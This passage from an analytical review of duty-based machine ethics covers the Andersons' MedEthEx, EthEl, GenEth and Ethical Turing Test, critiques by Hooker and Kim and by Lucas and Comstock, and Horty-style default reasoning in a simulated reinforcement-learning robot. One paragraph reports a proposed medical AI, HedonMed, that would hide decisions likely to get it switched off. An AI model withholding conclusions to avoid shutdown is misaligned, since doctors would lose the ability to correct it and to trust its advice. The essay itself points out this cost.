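These weights do not match MedEthEx in all 18 cases, because a little preventable harm would no longer by itself justify trying again. Raising the score for a fully autonomous refusal to 6 solves this too, with weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1. Such a refusal then counts for 7, while harm and lost benefit can add up to at most 4.4 + 2.4 = 6.8. A refusal that is not fully autonomous counts for 2. Some harm (2.2) or a great loss of benefit (2.4) outweighs it, but a small loss of benefit (1.2) does not.

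So the four cases rule out a weighted sum on the team's scale, but one is possible on a different scale. Clauses still have a practical advantage because they depend only on which differentials are larger, not by how much, so nobody has to decide whether a fully autonomous refusal deserves a 2, a 4 or a 6. A doctor can also read a clause and disagree with it, which is harder with a weight of 0.6.

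### EthEl and the Nao robot

The Andersons next used the principle in a machine that acts on its own. EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare robot", reminds patients to take their medicine and decides what to do when they refuse. Notifying the doctor or another overseer replaces trying again, since both challenge the patient's decision. The same three duties apply.

According to the Andersons' article in Scientific American, the overseer gives the robot five pieces of information about each medicine: when to take it, the greatest harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, the greatest good the medicine could do, and how long that good would take to be lost. The robot uses these to calculate how the duty values change over time. It reminds the patient once reminding becomes preferable to not reminding, and contacts the overseer once the patient could be harmed or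 could lose considerable benefit. The version on Nao could walk to the patient, bring the medicine, talk to her and e-mail the overseer. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle.

In an invented example, missing a dose leads to severe harm after four hours, and the danger grows evenly from 0 to 2 over that time. After one hour, notifying the doctor scores +0.5 for non-maleficence and not notifying scores -0.5. The differential has reached 1, the bound in the clause from case 3, so the robot sends its e-mail. If the medicine would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, the beneficence differential never exceeds 2, which is below the required 3, so the robot may remind her but doesn't notify the doctor.

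The principle in Scientific American leaves out MedEthEx's condition that the patient's refusal be less than fully autonomous. The robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely reduce the patient's welfare. MedEthEx would advise a doctor to accept the religious patient's refusal of the antibiotic, but the robot would report it. This can be defended, because a robot in 2010 could hardly judge whether a patient's reasons were her own, and a doctor who receives the e-mail can still respect her decision. But the patient loses some privacy, and the scale gives every notification the same small penalty.

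### GenEth and the search for missing duties

MedEthEx cannot discover a missing duty, since its designers fixed the duties and the scales in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, proposed that a machine could also learn the relevant features and duties through a dialogue with ethicists. They built this approach into GenEth, which starts with no duties. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, then enters cases one by one, stating for each which action is preferable and which features make it so.

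One such dialogue concerned a robot that must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient does not take her medicine. The differentials below are the values for notifying minus those for not notifying, in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| Case | Preferable action | Differential | What the ethicist adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient refuses a dose and will come to harm without it | Notify | 2, 0, -2 | A duty to minimise harm |
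| She refuses a dose that would make her slightly more comfortable | Do not notify | 0, 2, -2 | Duties to maximise benefit and respect for autonomy |
| She refuses a dose that would end debilitating symptoms | Notify | 0, 4, -2 | A wider scale for benefit |
| She does not respond at all, and the dose would make her slightly more comfortable | Notify | 0, 2, -2 | A duty to maximise interaction |

The first problem arose with the second case. The preferable action, not notifying, lacks the benefit of the medicine, so GenEth inferred a duty to minimise benefit and prompted the ethicist to confirm it. The ethicist refused, and GenEth changed it to a duty to maximise benefit. But then the preferable action did worse on the only duty in the case. GenEth requires a preferable action to do better on at least one duty, so it prompted the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist added respect for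 autonomy to this case and then to the first.

The third case initially had the same values as the second, (0, 2, -2), but the opposite answer. GenEth detects such contradictions automatically and prompts the ethicist either to change one of the answers or to find a difference between the cases. These cases differed in degree, so the ethicist widened the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2, which raised the differential to 4.

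The fourth case contradicted the second in the same way, but a wider scale would not have resolved the contradiction, because the possible benefit was just as small. The patient's failure to answer was what mattered, so the ethicist added interaction as a new feature. The overseer now hears about a patient who does not answer, even if the missed dose hardly matters.

After the third case, GenEth's principle was to notify if doing so reduces harm or secures a great benefit, and otherwise to respect the patient's wishes. This agrees with the principle the Andersons had given the Nao robot. The first case in the dialogue involved some harm but no loss of benefit, a combination MedEthEx had to reach by generalising. Here an ethicist judged it directly and gave the same answer as MedEthEx.

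The dialogue is the closest the Andersons come to a full reflective equilibrium, because the ethicist can revise a judgement as well as the principle. It can also show whether two ethicists disagree about which features a case has, how strongly each feature is present, or how much weight each should get. But a mistaken judgement can survive if the ethicist protects it by adding a feature instead of revising it.

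### When a car should take over from its driver

Anderson and Anderson also used GenEth for a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist entered six cases and ended up with five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people.

| Situation | Preferable action |
|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control |
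| The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control |
| The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control |
| The driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind | Take control |
| The driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control |
| The driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control |

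The first two cases, which involve only collisions, lanes and autonomy, show how GenEth learns. In the first, leaving the driver in control is better by 2 on autonomy, and the two actions are otherwise equal. GenEth starts with a lower bound of -2 on every duty, which allows everything. Raising the bound for autonomy to -1 excludes the wrong action, whose differential is -2. In the second case, taking control is better by 2 on staying in lane and worse by 2 on autonomy. The rule learned so far would exclude it, so GenEth adds a clause that makes an action preferable if it is better by at least 1 on staying in lane.

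The speeding cases produce a clause under which an action that better upholds the speed limit is preferable only if it is not noticeably worse at preventing imminent harm. The car therefore stops the reckless driver but not the one on the way to hospital. A fixed ranking that always put the speed limit above the driver's autonomy would have stopped both, unless another rule ranked above the speed limit.

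After all six cases, other clauses are still too broad. One makes an action preferable whenever it does better on staying in lane, whatever else is at stake. Suppose a car can either stay in its lane and hit a child or leave the lane and miss her. Staying is preferable under the lane clause, but leaving is preferable under the clause about imminent harm. If an ethicist entered this case, GenEth would have to narrow the lane clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might have to do.

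They prefer inductive logic programming to other kinds of machine learning for two further reasons. It can work with a handful of examples, which suits a field where agreed cases are scarce. It also lets a designer trace each of the machine's choices to a clause, and each clause to the cases behind it, so the robot's explanation can include a comparable case that ethicists have judged. *METHAD*, a later medical adviser that also uses Beauchamp and Childress's principles, instead learns a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of causal links between the facts of a case.

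### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its answers, without first defining intelligence. Anderson and Anderson adapted the idea to ethics. In their Ethical Turing Test, ethicists and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. The Andersons compare the machine with ethicists to hold its principles to the highest standard.

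The researchers gave 28 questions to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. The questions came from four domains in which the researchers had used GenEth: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% were training cases and the rest were new. One new question described a driver starting to brake for a bale of hay, this time with no mention of a vehicle behind.

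| Ethicist | Answers that differed from GenEth's | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The project's ethicist | 0 of 28 | 100% |
| Two others | 3 of 28 each | 89% |
| Another | 4 of 28 | 86% |
| Another | 7 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 17 of 140 | 88% |

Without the project's own ethicist, agreement falls from 88% to 85% (95 of 112 answers), which is still clearly better than the 50% or so expected from guessing between two actions. Both figures combine questions about training cases with questions about new ones. GenEth reproduces its training cases by design, so the questions about them test only whether other ethicists share the judgements that went into it. Just 11 questions tested whether its principles extend to new cases, which is very few for four domains.

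Anderson and Anderson point out that on each of the 28 questions, most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth, and they conclude that there was a consensus on all 28. But the 17 differing answers fell on 11 questions, never more than two to a question, so on six of the questions two ethicists must have disagreed with GenEth. The project's ethicist was never one of those two, so the four outside ethicists were evenly split on these six questions. By the Andersons' own rule against automating decisions on which ethicists disagree, these six dilemmas are doubtful candidates.

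The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma with which MedEthEx began, although the Andersons had started with medicine because they expected more agreement there. They reply that a machine is less likely to work on its own in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the three domains better suited to autonomous systems. They also think clearer wording would raise the scores, which is plausible, since an ethicist may read more or less harm into a short description than the Andersons intended.

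### Choosing among many actions

A robot in a care home usually has more than two actions to choose from. The Andersons worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on a later robot, again a Nao. It can charge its batteries, look for tasks, engage with a patient, remind her to take her medicine, warn her if she does not comply, or notify an overseer. It has seven duties: to honour commitments, to stay ready for work, to minimise harm, to do good, to respect autonomy, to avoid leaving a patient without interaction for too long, and to avoid leaving her immobile for too long.

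A principle that compares two actions is enough to rank them all, in the same way that a computer can put a list of names in order if it has a rule for which of two names comes first. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, describe the steps:

1. The robot works out the current value of each duty for each action, using its sensors and what the overseer has told it.
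2. It sorts the actions with the learned principle, grouping together any that are equally preferable.
3. It takes an action from the top group. If there are several, any of them will do.
4. It carries out the action through smaller movements that have no ethical significance of their own, and sorts again when the situation changes.

With Berenz's control software, the robot can repeat the decision about ten times a second. It chooses from the same set of actions each time, but their ranking changes with their duty values. For example, charging gradually moves up the ranking as the battery runs down, until it comes first.

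To illustrate this, the Andersons imagine a day in a care home. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot he will take his medicine later. At this point the medicine would only make him more comfortable, so the robot accepts the delay and goes on with its rounds, fetching a book for someone who can't reach it. Later, according to a doctor's instructions, the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. The robot reminds him again and, when he ignores it, goes to find a nurse.

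The values from the GenEth dialogue explain the change. At the first refusal, the differential for notifying someone is roughly (0, 2, -2), which does not satisfy any clause of the medication principle. Once pain is likely, the differential is closer to (2, 0, -2), which satisfies the clause about harm, so nobody had to program a rule about how many times a resident may postpone his medicine.

In this design, ethics determines everything the robot does. Many other proposals for safe robots use ethical rules only to block forbidden actions and leave the choice among the rest to ordinary planning. The Andersons argue that behaving well also means bringing about good outcomes, so a robot should sometimes help someone without being asked. They count charging as an ethical choice too, since a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone.

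Sorting is reliable only if the principle ranks all the actions consistently. If the robot should prefer A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. It should never prefer each of two actions to the other, as the driving principle does in the case of the child. The Andersons assume that their principles meet these conditions. But GenEth checks a principle only against the pairs of actions that ethicists have entered, while a robot with six possible actions has 15 pairs, whose values keep changing throughout the day.

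## Objections to learned duty principles, with the replies

Anderson and colleagues put consistency first among their tests for a moral theory. MedEthEx's four clauses pass this test on the 18 cases of their own dilemma but often fail it on other cases.

### Clauses that contradict each other

Suppose one action is better than another by 1 on non-maleficence, equal on beneficence and worse by 1 on autonomy, a differential of (1, 0, -1). The clause that MedEthEx learned from the case of the patient with the virus sets lower bounds of -1, -3 and -1, so this action is preferable. But the other action's differential, (-1, 0, 1), also meets those bounds, so each action is preferable to the other. This contradiction doesn't arise in the original dilemma because its autonomy values always differ by at least 2.

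If each duty's differential can run from -4 to 4, there are 728 combinations in which the two actions have different values. In 150 of them, the clauses make each action preferable to the other, including some where one action is clearly better. For example, an action with the differential (-1, -3, -1) is worse than its alternative on all three duties, yet one clause makes it preferable. As the danger of a missed dose grew, a medication robot using these clauses would also reach a contradiction at (1, 0, -2), where one clause makes notifying the doctor preferable and another makes not notifying preferable.

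In a published conversation, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson says that a machine facing a close conflict can choose either action when time is up. He recalls a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky: "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." Choosing either action is sensible when the duties are nearly balanced, but here it would sometimes let the robot pick an action that is worse in every respect.

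The clash also affects sorting, which needs a transitive ordering. Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can supply one. But five actions could differ only in non-maleficence, with values of 2, 1, 0, -1 and -2. The virus clause makes each action preferable to the one before it. If the ordering were transitive, the last action, which allows severe harm, would be preferable to the first, which prevents it, but no clause gives that result. The robot's choice may then depend on which actions it compares first.

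In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons say that their approach "does not permit inconsistency", because the learning process has to resolve contradictions. This claim holds for the cases that ethicists enter, because GenEth tightens its clauses until none of them covers a wrong answer. But after four driving cases, one clause still wrongly covered leaving a driver in control who was speeding recklessly or who hadn't begun to brake for a person ahead. Entering those two cases made GenEth narrow the clause.

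This approach repairs a principle one case at a time. The value ranges in the driving example allow 18,225 differentials, but the six cases and their reversals settle the answers for only 12 of them. Anderson and Anderson call the answers to untested cases provisional. Provisional answers are reasonable from an adviser whose user can object, but more worrying in a robot that chooses an action ten times a second.

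A more cautious learner could avoid the contradictions by making each clause cover only differentials that are at least as high, on every duty, as those of the training case it was learned from. The table compares this learner with MedEthEx on the 728 combinations.

| Result | MedEthEx's clauses | Cautious clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one action is preferable | 578 | 482 |
| Each action is preferable to the other | 150 | 0 |
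| Neither action is preferable | 0 | 246 |

The cautious clauses are consistent but leave two of the original 18 cases undecided. Anderson and colleagues knowingly chose the bolder method. They describe some of the space their clauses cover as "somewhat speculative" and expect later cases to correct it. A designer could keep the bold clauses and remove the contradictions before the robot goes into service. A computer can check a few thousand differentials almost instantly and send every contradiction to an ethicist. This fault is one of the easier ones to fix, though it would take the ethicist a lot of work.

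### Whose intuitions

Even a perfectly consistent principle could be consistently wrong. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes MedEthEx and EthEl as deriving their rules from the intuitions of biomedical ethicists, and Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, think this is a mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

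1. A principle learned from intuitions is only as reliable as those intuitions.
2. People's moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of the situation, and ethicists' intuitions are not much better than anyone else's.
3. One of the main reasons for building autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars, is to avoid human error.
4. Designers should therefore not base a machine's ethics on human intuitions.

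The first premise is too strong. If five ethicists err independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Agreement between ethicists is therefore some evidence that they are right, though it doesn't protect against errors they share.

The evidence for the second premise is weaker for ethicists. Hooker and Kim cite a review of research on professional ethicists, but they concede in a footnote that it covers how well ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs and does not cover their intuitions about cases. They infer their claim about those intuitions.

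Michael Anderson replies that ethics has its experts like any other academic discipline, and that ordinary people's judgements are full of partiality and inconsistency. The Andersons also think that asking how machines should treat us gives ethicists a fresh perspective, because they are no longer trying to protect their own position in life. They compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance. The comparison answers the worry about self-interest well, but it doesn't help if the wording of a case sways everyone who reads it. Designers could test for that by giving different ethicists differently worded versions of each training case.

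### When doing nothing is also a choice

Hooker and Kim also object that a method based on intuition has nothing to offer where ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that machines should not act autonomously in such areas. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to choose, and that the Andersons themselves hope machine ethics will make progress on dilemmas that ethicists cannot resolve.

A request for wine shows how soon the difficulty arises. The critics whom Poulsen and colleagues were answering had asked whether a care robot should bring a patient a fourth glass. Three of the replies discuss the case:

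- Adam Poulsen would design the robot to put well-being ahead of pleasure.
- The Andersons would have it follow the doctor's instructions, which might mean refusing the wine and contacting her.
- Erica Neely thinks a care robot should probably refuse, since the patient has accepted its help with his health. But she would have it weigh his comfort more heavily if he were dying, and she thinks a robot that merely fetches things for its owner should bring the wine.

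A robot that waited for them to agree would in effect be refusing the wine. In a care home this hardly matters, because the robot can ask a nurse and the delay does little harm. The Andersons' reply works well there, but it works badly for a car with only a second before a collision.

Susan Leigh Anderson now accepts something close to this about cars. In the 2021 conversation, she says that she and Michael had until recently opposed autonomous machines wherever life-and-death decisions arise, but she now thinks driverless cars are different because they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who are often tired, distracted or impaired. Keeping the cars off the road is also a choice. By Leben's figures, if the cars were ten times safer, that choice would mean about 27,000 more fatal crashes a year in the United States alone. To win public support, she would let people say what cars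 should do when someone may die and then adopt the majority's view, perhaps separately in each society.

She argues that this fits her old position, since humans would still make the life-and-death decisions by giving the cars their rules. That is partly right, but the cars would now act on questions where ethicists disagree, which the old position ruled out. They would also follow the opinions of people whom the Andersons had earlier called unlikely to be the best judges. She defends the vote mainly as a way to get safer cars accepted, not to find the right answer. So the reply that machines should act only where there is consensus holds for robots that can hand a decision to someone else, but the Andersons have in effect given it up for cars.

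Letting the robot choose either action when time runs out doesn't resolve disagreement among ethicists, because disagreement is different from a tie. If half the ethicists think swerving is gravely wrong and the other half think the same of braking, none of them thinks the two actions are equally acceptable. A random choice might still be the fairest compromise.

### One manager and ten thousand shareholders

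In their objection about autonomy, Hooker and Kim describe a company whose manager is unjustly accused of fraud. By testifying falsely against her, the company could send her to prison, satisfy the media and raise its share price. If each of 10,000 shareholders gains 1 unit of benefit, the system must value the violation of her autonomy at -10,001 to avoid endorsing the false testimony. With a single shareholder, -2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people gain from violating it.

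This is a convincing objection to adding up duty values. The Andersons' first program for Ross's duties did add them up, but MedEthEx and GenEth do not. Anderson and colleagues include the number of people affected in the duty value, along with the intensity and duration of the effect, and cap the value at 2. All four of MedEthEx's clauses also require an autonomy differential of at least -2. If prison scores -2 for autonomy and leaving her alone scores +2, the differential is -4, and no clause permits the false testimony however many shareholders there are.

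But this protection depends on how someone scores the case. If prison scored -1 and leaving the manager alone +1, the differential would be -2. The clause that MedEthEx learned from the patient with the growth on his face would then make the false testimony preferable, because it allows any amount of harm in return for a great benefit. That caused no problem in the patient's case, since the doctor pressing him is trying to help him. The company, however, would be helping other people at the manager's expense, and the duty value for benefit is the same whoever receives it.

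The limit of 2 also has a drawback. Rescuing three people and rescuing three hundred might both score 2, although the difference surely should affect a rescue robot's decision. A wider scale would distinguish the two but bring back some of the pressure on the manager. A designer could instead keep a separate duty not to use one person for the benefit of others, which an ethicist could add using GenEth.

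### Testing reasons instead of weighing duties

Hooker and Kim want to replace the weighing of duties with tests of whether an action's reasons are coherent. They start from the idea that every action has the form of a rule: if such-and-such reasons apply, do this. Reasons that justify an action for one person must justify it for anyone to whom they apply. An action therefore passes their generalisation test only if the agent can rationally believe that her reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same. In symbols:

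◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

C(a) means that the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) means that she performs the action. The last part means that everyone to whom the reasons apply acts on them. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that".

Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants one and can get away with it. The theft fails the test because if everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock up its watches and hire guards, and she could no longer get away with it.

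A second principle forbids actions that interfere with other people's coherent plans, unless they have given informed consent. Pulling someone off an empty street interferes with her plan to cross, but pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not, because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming. Among the actions that pass both tests, a third principle requires one that the agent can rationally believe will produce the most utility. The second principle rules out imprisoning the manager, because prison would interfere with almost everything she plans to do, so the shareholders' gains are never considered.

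The tests need a good deal of information, starting with the agent's true reasons, stated as generally as possible. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver who uses his siren to get to a meeting with his boss. If his reasons mention the boss, the plan passes, because too few drivers are ever in that position for the city to crack down. But if he would also have used the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he is late for something important, and the plan fails. A robot has no private motives to uncover, so its programmers must decide how general its reasons are.

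They must also know how people would respond if everyone acted alike, what it is rational to believe about that, and what counts as interference, a term Hooker and Kim leave undefined. Hooker and Kim accept that people will have to supply all this for now, and propose that researchers begin with an artificial world in which every agent's plans are precisely defined. They insist that humans need only make factual judgements, but deciding which description of an action gives the real reasons for it seems to require more than that.

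In the medication case, the Andersons hold that a robot should not report a patient who refuses a dose that would only make her more comfortable, since reporting her would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in the book by Buchanan and Brock that the Andersons relied on, but found only the two philosophers' expert opinion. On Hooker and Kim's own view, reporting her violates nothing, because her possible preference that the overseer not know does not count as a plan. Since they also assume that reporting produces more utility, their principles imply that the robot should report her.

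They reach a different answer if a report would make the patient lose some privileges she plans to use. The robot may then report her only if she agreed to this beforehand, understood the consequences and had a realistic alternative. This rule is sensible and more precise than a penalty of -1 for every notification. But their principles would let a robot report nearly everything a patient does, as long as she lost no privileges and the reports interfered with none of her plans. Most people would call that an invasion of privacy, and it is hard to explain why they are right without relying on intuition.

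The tests also do not resolve some conflicts of obligations. If a car is certain to injure someone whichever way it steers, every manoeuvre interferes with somebody's plans. The third principle compares only actions that have passed the first two tests, so it has nothing to compare. Asimov's First Law fails in the same case. Hooker and Kim could add a rule for choosing the least serious interference, but they would then need a way to weigh interferences against each other.

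### Whether one duty is enough

A utilitarian might accept the Andersons' verdicts and deny that a machine needs several duties to reach them. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, argue this on behalf of satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. "Satisficing" means choosing an option that is good enough, taking into account the cost of looking for a better one, and "hedonistic" means that only happiness counts as good. Their argument is a short syllogism:

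1. For people, the duty that overrides all others is to satisfice expected welfare.
2. Whatever duties people have, artificial agents have too, and no others.
3. So for artificial agents as well, the duty that overrides all others is to satisfice expected welfare.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument succeeds if they are true. Lucas and Comstock mostly assume the first premise. They set aside rival theories for resting on assumptions that Lucas and Comstock don't share, such as a divine lawgiver or a fixed human nature, but Ross's case of the secret promise to a dying man depends on neither.

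It is also unclear what the first premise requires. The paper calls a decision adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Yet it would have a doctor leave Paul in mild pain so that Peter can have the medicine he needs to survive, which makes Paul less happy. When obligations conflict, often every option makes someone worse off. By the end of the paper, the machine's only duty is to produce the greatest good, which is no longer satisficing.

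For the second premise, they consider only one duty that a machine might have and a person might not, a duty always to defer to human judgement. They reject it because human judgement is prone to prejudice. But designers may also have given a machine the wrong values, and someone has to be able to correct it, so there is a reason for machines to defer that doesn't apply to people. Michael Anderson mentions another possible duty, a robot's duty to maintain itself. He bases it on the robot's need to keep serving its user, not on any moral standing the robot has, whereas people may look after themselves for their own sake.

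*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* imagines a medical robot, HedonMed, that ends up deferring anyway. According to the paper, if HedonMed predicts that a decision will seem so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch it off, it has a decisive reason not to announce that decision. This would keep its advice close to what doctors accept, but it would also give them a reason to wonder which conclusions it was withholding.

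The claim of redundancy rests on the medication case, in which Lucas and Comstock say their theory and the Andersons' reach the same verdict. This is weak evidence, because Lucas and Comstock would set HedonMed's first values from the same expert judgements. They also describe EthEl as adding up its three duty values for each action, which the Andersons' learned principle does not do. When a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, trying again to persuade him totals 2 + 2 - 1 = 3 and accepting his refusal totals -2 - 2 + 2 = -2. The doctor would try again if she went by these totals, but under the learned principle she should accept his refusal.

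That patient's case best separates the two theories. Lucas and Comstock say that HedonMed would override a fully autonomous decision on the rare occasions when welfare required it, but they set aside the question of patients' religious views as too difficult. So the two theories agree in the easier cases but probably disagree in this one.

Utilitarians have a stronger case when they accuse the Andersons of begging the question. The Andersons prefer Ross's theory partly because it allows "needed exceptions" to each duty, but a utilitarian will ask who has shown that the exceptions are needed. Appealing to ethicists' intuitions won't persuade someone who thinks theory should sometimes correct those intuitions.

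Michael Anderson has since offered a better defence. He allows that utilitarians might be right that only net good matters, but thinks a machine may need finer distinctions to make its reasoning clear. A robot that reports "harm 2, autonomy -2" gives a doctor more information than one that reports a single total. The dispute also makes little practical difference for now, because Lucas and Comstock admit that their theory needs technology that did not exist when they wrote. Until that technology exists, they would have machines use rules of thumb much like Ross's duties.

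### Who assigns the values

Each of these approaches needs someone to describe the situation in the right terms before the machine can decide anything. MedEthEx gets its duty values from a health worker's answers, and some of those answers determine the outcome. For many patients, the hardest question is whether a refusal is "fully autonomous". MedEthEx leaves that question, and with it most of the moral judgment, to the health worker.

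A disputed value can also turn a clear case into a contradiction. When a patient refuses a dose that would make her slightly more comfortable, the differential for reporting her is (0, 2, -2), and under MedEthEx's clauses not reporting is the only preferable action. If Hooker and Kim are right that reporting doesn't affect her autonomy, the differential changes to (0, 2, 0), and each action is preferable to the other.

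Lucas and Comstock think that any machine ethics will have this problem, their own included. They compare it to a doctor asking a patient to rate her pain from 1 to 10. The question is annoying, but most people eventually give a number or a range. That seems right for pain, which the patient feels herself, but it is less reassuring for how much an action violates someone else's autonomy, since there may be no single person who can know. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, which presents a later adviser for a range of clinical dilemmas, still calls it a "difficult task" to turn beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy into something a program can measure. The adviser's input parameters came from a set of clinical cases.

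Susan Leigh Anderson replies that each machine should be kept to a particular domain, where only a limited number of features matter and ethicists can list them in advance. She adds that a robot never has to work out whether a situation is morally significant, because its principle governs everything it does, however trivial. The robot must still notice that a silent patient is unconscious rather than asleep, and if it gets this wrong, it will apply a sound principle to the wrong case. Michael Anderson points out that people make such mistakes too. But a nurse who is unsure can look more closely, while a robot will do so only if its duty values reflect how uncertain it is. The scale from -2 to 2 doesn't represent uncertainty, so a designer would have to add it.

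## Duties as defeasible reasons in reinforcement learning and language models

A designer can avoid assigning values to duties by ranking reasons instead. Each duty becomes a rule with exceptions, and the robot needs only a priority order for rules that conflict. The American philosopher John Horty worked out much of the logic for this, and researchers at Saarland University in Germany have used it in a simulated robot that learns its duties from correction. Language models, which can now control robots too, instead learn norms from text and from people's ratings of their answers, usually without any explicit order of priority.

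### Rules with exceptions

Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, use an example much like Ross's promise and accident. You have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. Two rules apply:

- Lunch rule: you have arranged to meet Emma → meet Emma.
- Rescue rule: Max is drowning → rescue Max.

If these rules held without exception, they would lead to a contradiction, because you cannot follow both. Horty treats them as default rules, which support their conclusions unless something defeats them. He then adds a priority order, which here puts the rescue rule above the lunch rule. The order contains no numbers, so it doesn't specify how much more the rescue matters.

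To find out what you ought to do, the logic looks for a set of rules that you could accept together. Each rule in the set has to pass three tests:

- The facts trigger it, which means that its condition is true.
- Its conclusion is compatible with the conclusions of the accepted rules.
- No triggered rule of higher priority contradicts it.

The set must also contain every rule that passes. The lunch rule fails the third test, since the rescue rule is triggered, ranks higher and contradicts it. The rescue rule passes all three, so you ought to rescue Max. Without the priority order, you could accept either rule but not both, and the logic would not determine which. The lunch rule stays on the list even when it is overridden, much as Ross holds that an overridden prima facie duty remains a real reason.

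Nair and Horty argue that weighing cannot explain every way one reason can defeat another. Suppose Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael tells you that Eric can't tell birds from other things. You still have no reason to think Tweety is not a bird, but Eric's report no longer counts as evidence that it is. They call this undercutting, as opposed to rebutting, where a stronger reason supports the opposite conclusion. A care robot needs to handle both. If it learns that its fall detector is broken, it should disregard the alarm rather than weigh it against its other tasks.

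The order in which you settle questions also matters. Before choosing between Emma and Max, you have to know that you can't do both, which may depend on whether a taxi could still get you to lunch.

### The robot that leaves to recharge

Choosing different numbers doesn't always change what a utility-maximising robot does. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) describe a hospital robot that can resuscitate the patient in front of it but would then have too little power to get back to its charger. If it recharges now, it will probably be able to resuscitate others later. Suppose there is a 60% chance that two later patients will need it. Recharging then saves 1.2 lives on average and staying saves 1, so a robot that maximises expected utility leaves the patient. Raising the value of a life doesn't change this, because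 it raises the value of both options in the same proportion.

Baum and colleagues think the robot ought to stay, and they propose sorting moral principles into ranked classes that restrict what it may do. A utilitarian will answer that the later patients matter as much as this one. But Baum and colleagues also point out that nobody would trust a robot they had seen turn away from a dying patient to charge its battery. A utilitarian can accept that argument, because the robot can't save patients if people refuse to use it.

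### A robot that learns its reasons

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed combining Horty's logic with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Lisa Dargasz built a working version for *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her robot carries packages across a bridge on a simulated 7-by-7 grid. People also use the bridge and sometimes fall into the river.

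The robot starts without moral rules and learns two from a "moral judge", which corrects it when it violates an obligation. If someone is on the bridge, the robot must not push anyone off, and if someone is in the water, it must rescue them as fast as possible. One neural network learns to find the way to the delivery point, another to perform rescues, and a third to predict which moves would push somebody off. The duty not to push is a constraint, so the robot can continue its delivery while a filter removes the dangerous moves. The duty to rescue is a goal, and when it applies, the rescue network takes over.

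Suppose the robot is on the bridge, a bystander is on the next square down, and someone is drowning beyond. The robot can move left, right, up or down, pull someone out, or wait. The rescue network selects down, so the rescue duty allows only that move, while the other duty allows every action except down. Since no action conforms to both duties, the robot adds this conflict to its list of facts and then applies Horty's tests.

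If the robot has not yet learned which duty ranks higher, it can accept either rule, and it picks one at random. Dargasz wants to keep it from standing still like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. Choosing at random makes sense in a simulation, where a wrong guess only produces a correction. It would be a poor policy on a real bridge, because the robot's ignorance of the right order doesn't make the two duties equally strong.

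Suppose the robot picks the duty not to push and steps left. The judge responds with an obligation, to rescue, and the reason for it, that someone is in the water. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule it has just acted on. From then on, it puts the rescue first whenever the two duties conflict. Giving this feedback is much easier for the judge than assigning duty values, since people naturally correct each other by giving reasons and seldom use numbers.

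The experiments could not reveal one weakness in the procedure, because their judge was a program that applied the same fixed rules throughout. As Dargasz describes it, the robot adds rankings but never removes any. A human judge might put the rescue first when the person in the water is struggling, and the bystander first when the person is floating calmly. The robot registers only that someone is in the water, so each rule would end up ranked above the other. Each would then defeat the other, and only the empty set would pass Horty's tests. The robot would recognise no obligation and could push the bystander in to deliver its package. Further correction would not help, because it only raises a rule above those the robot acted on, and here it acted on none. GenEth handles the same kind of contradiction by prompting the ethicist for a missing feature, and the bridge robot would need something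 similar.

### What happened on the bridge

The judge taught the robot to rank rescuing the person in the water above not pushing the bystander in. Ross usually ranks not injuring people above helping them. Dargasz defends the robot's reversed ranking by arguing that the judge doesn't know how long the person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push the bystander in.

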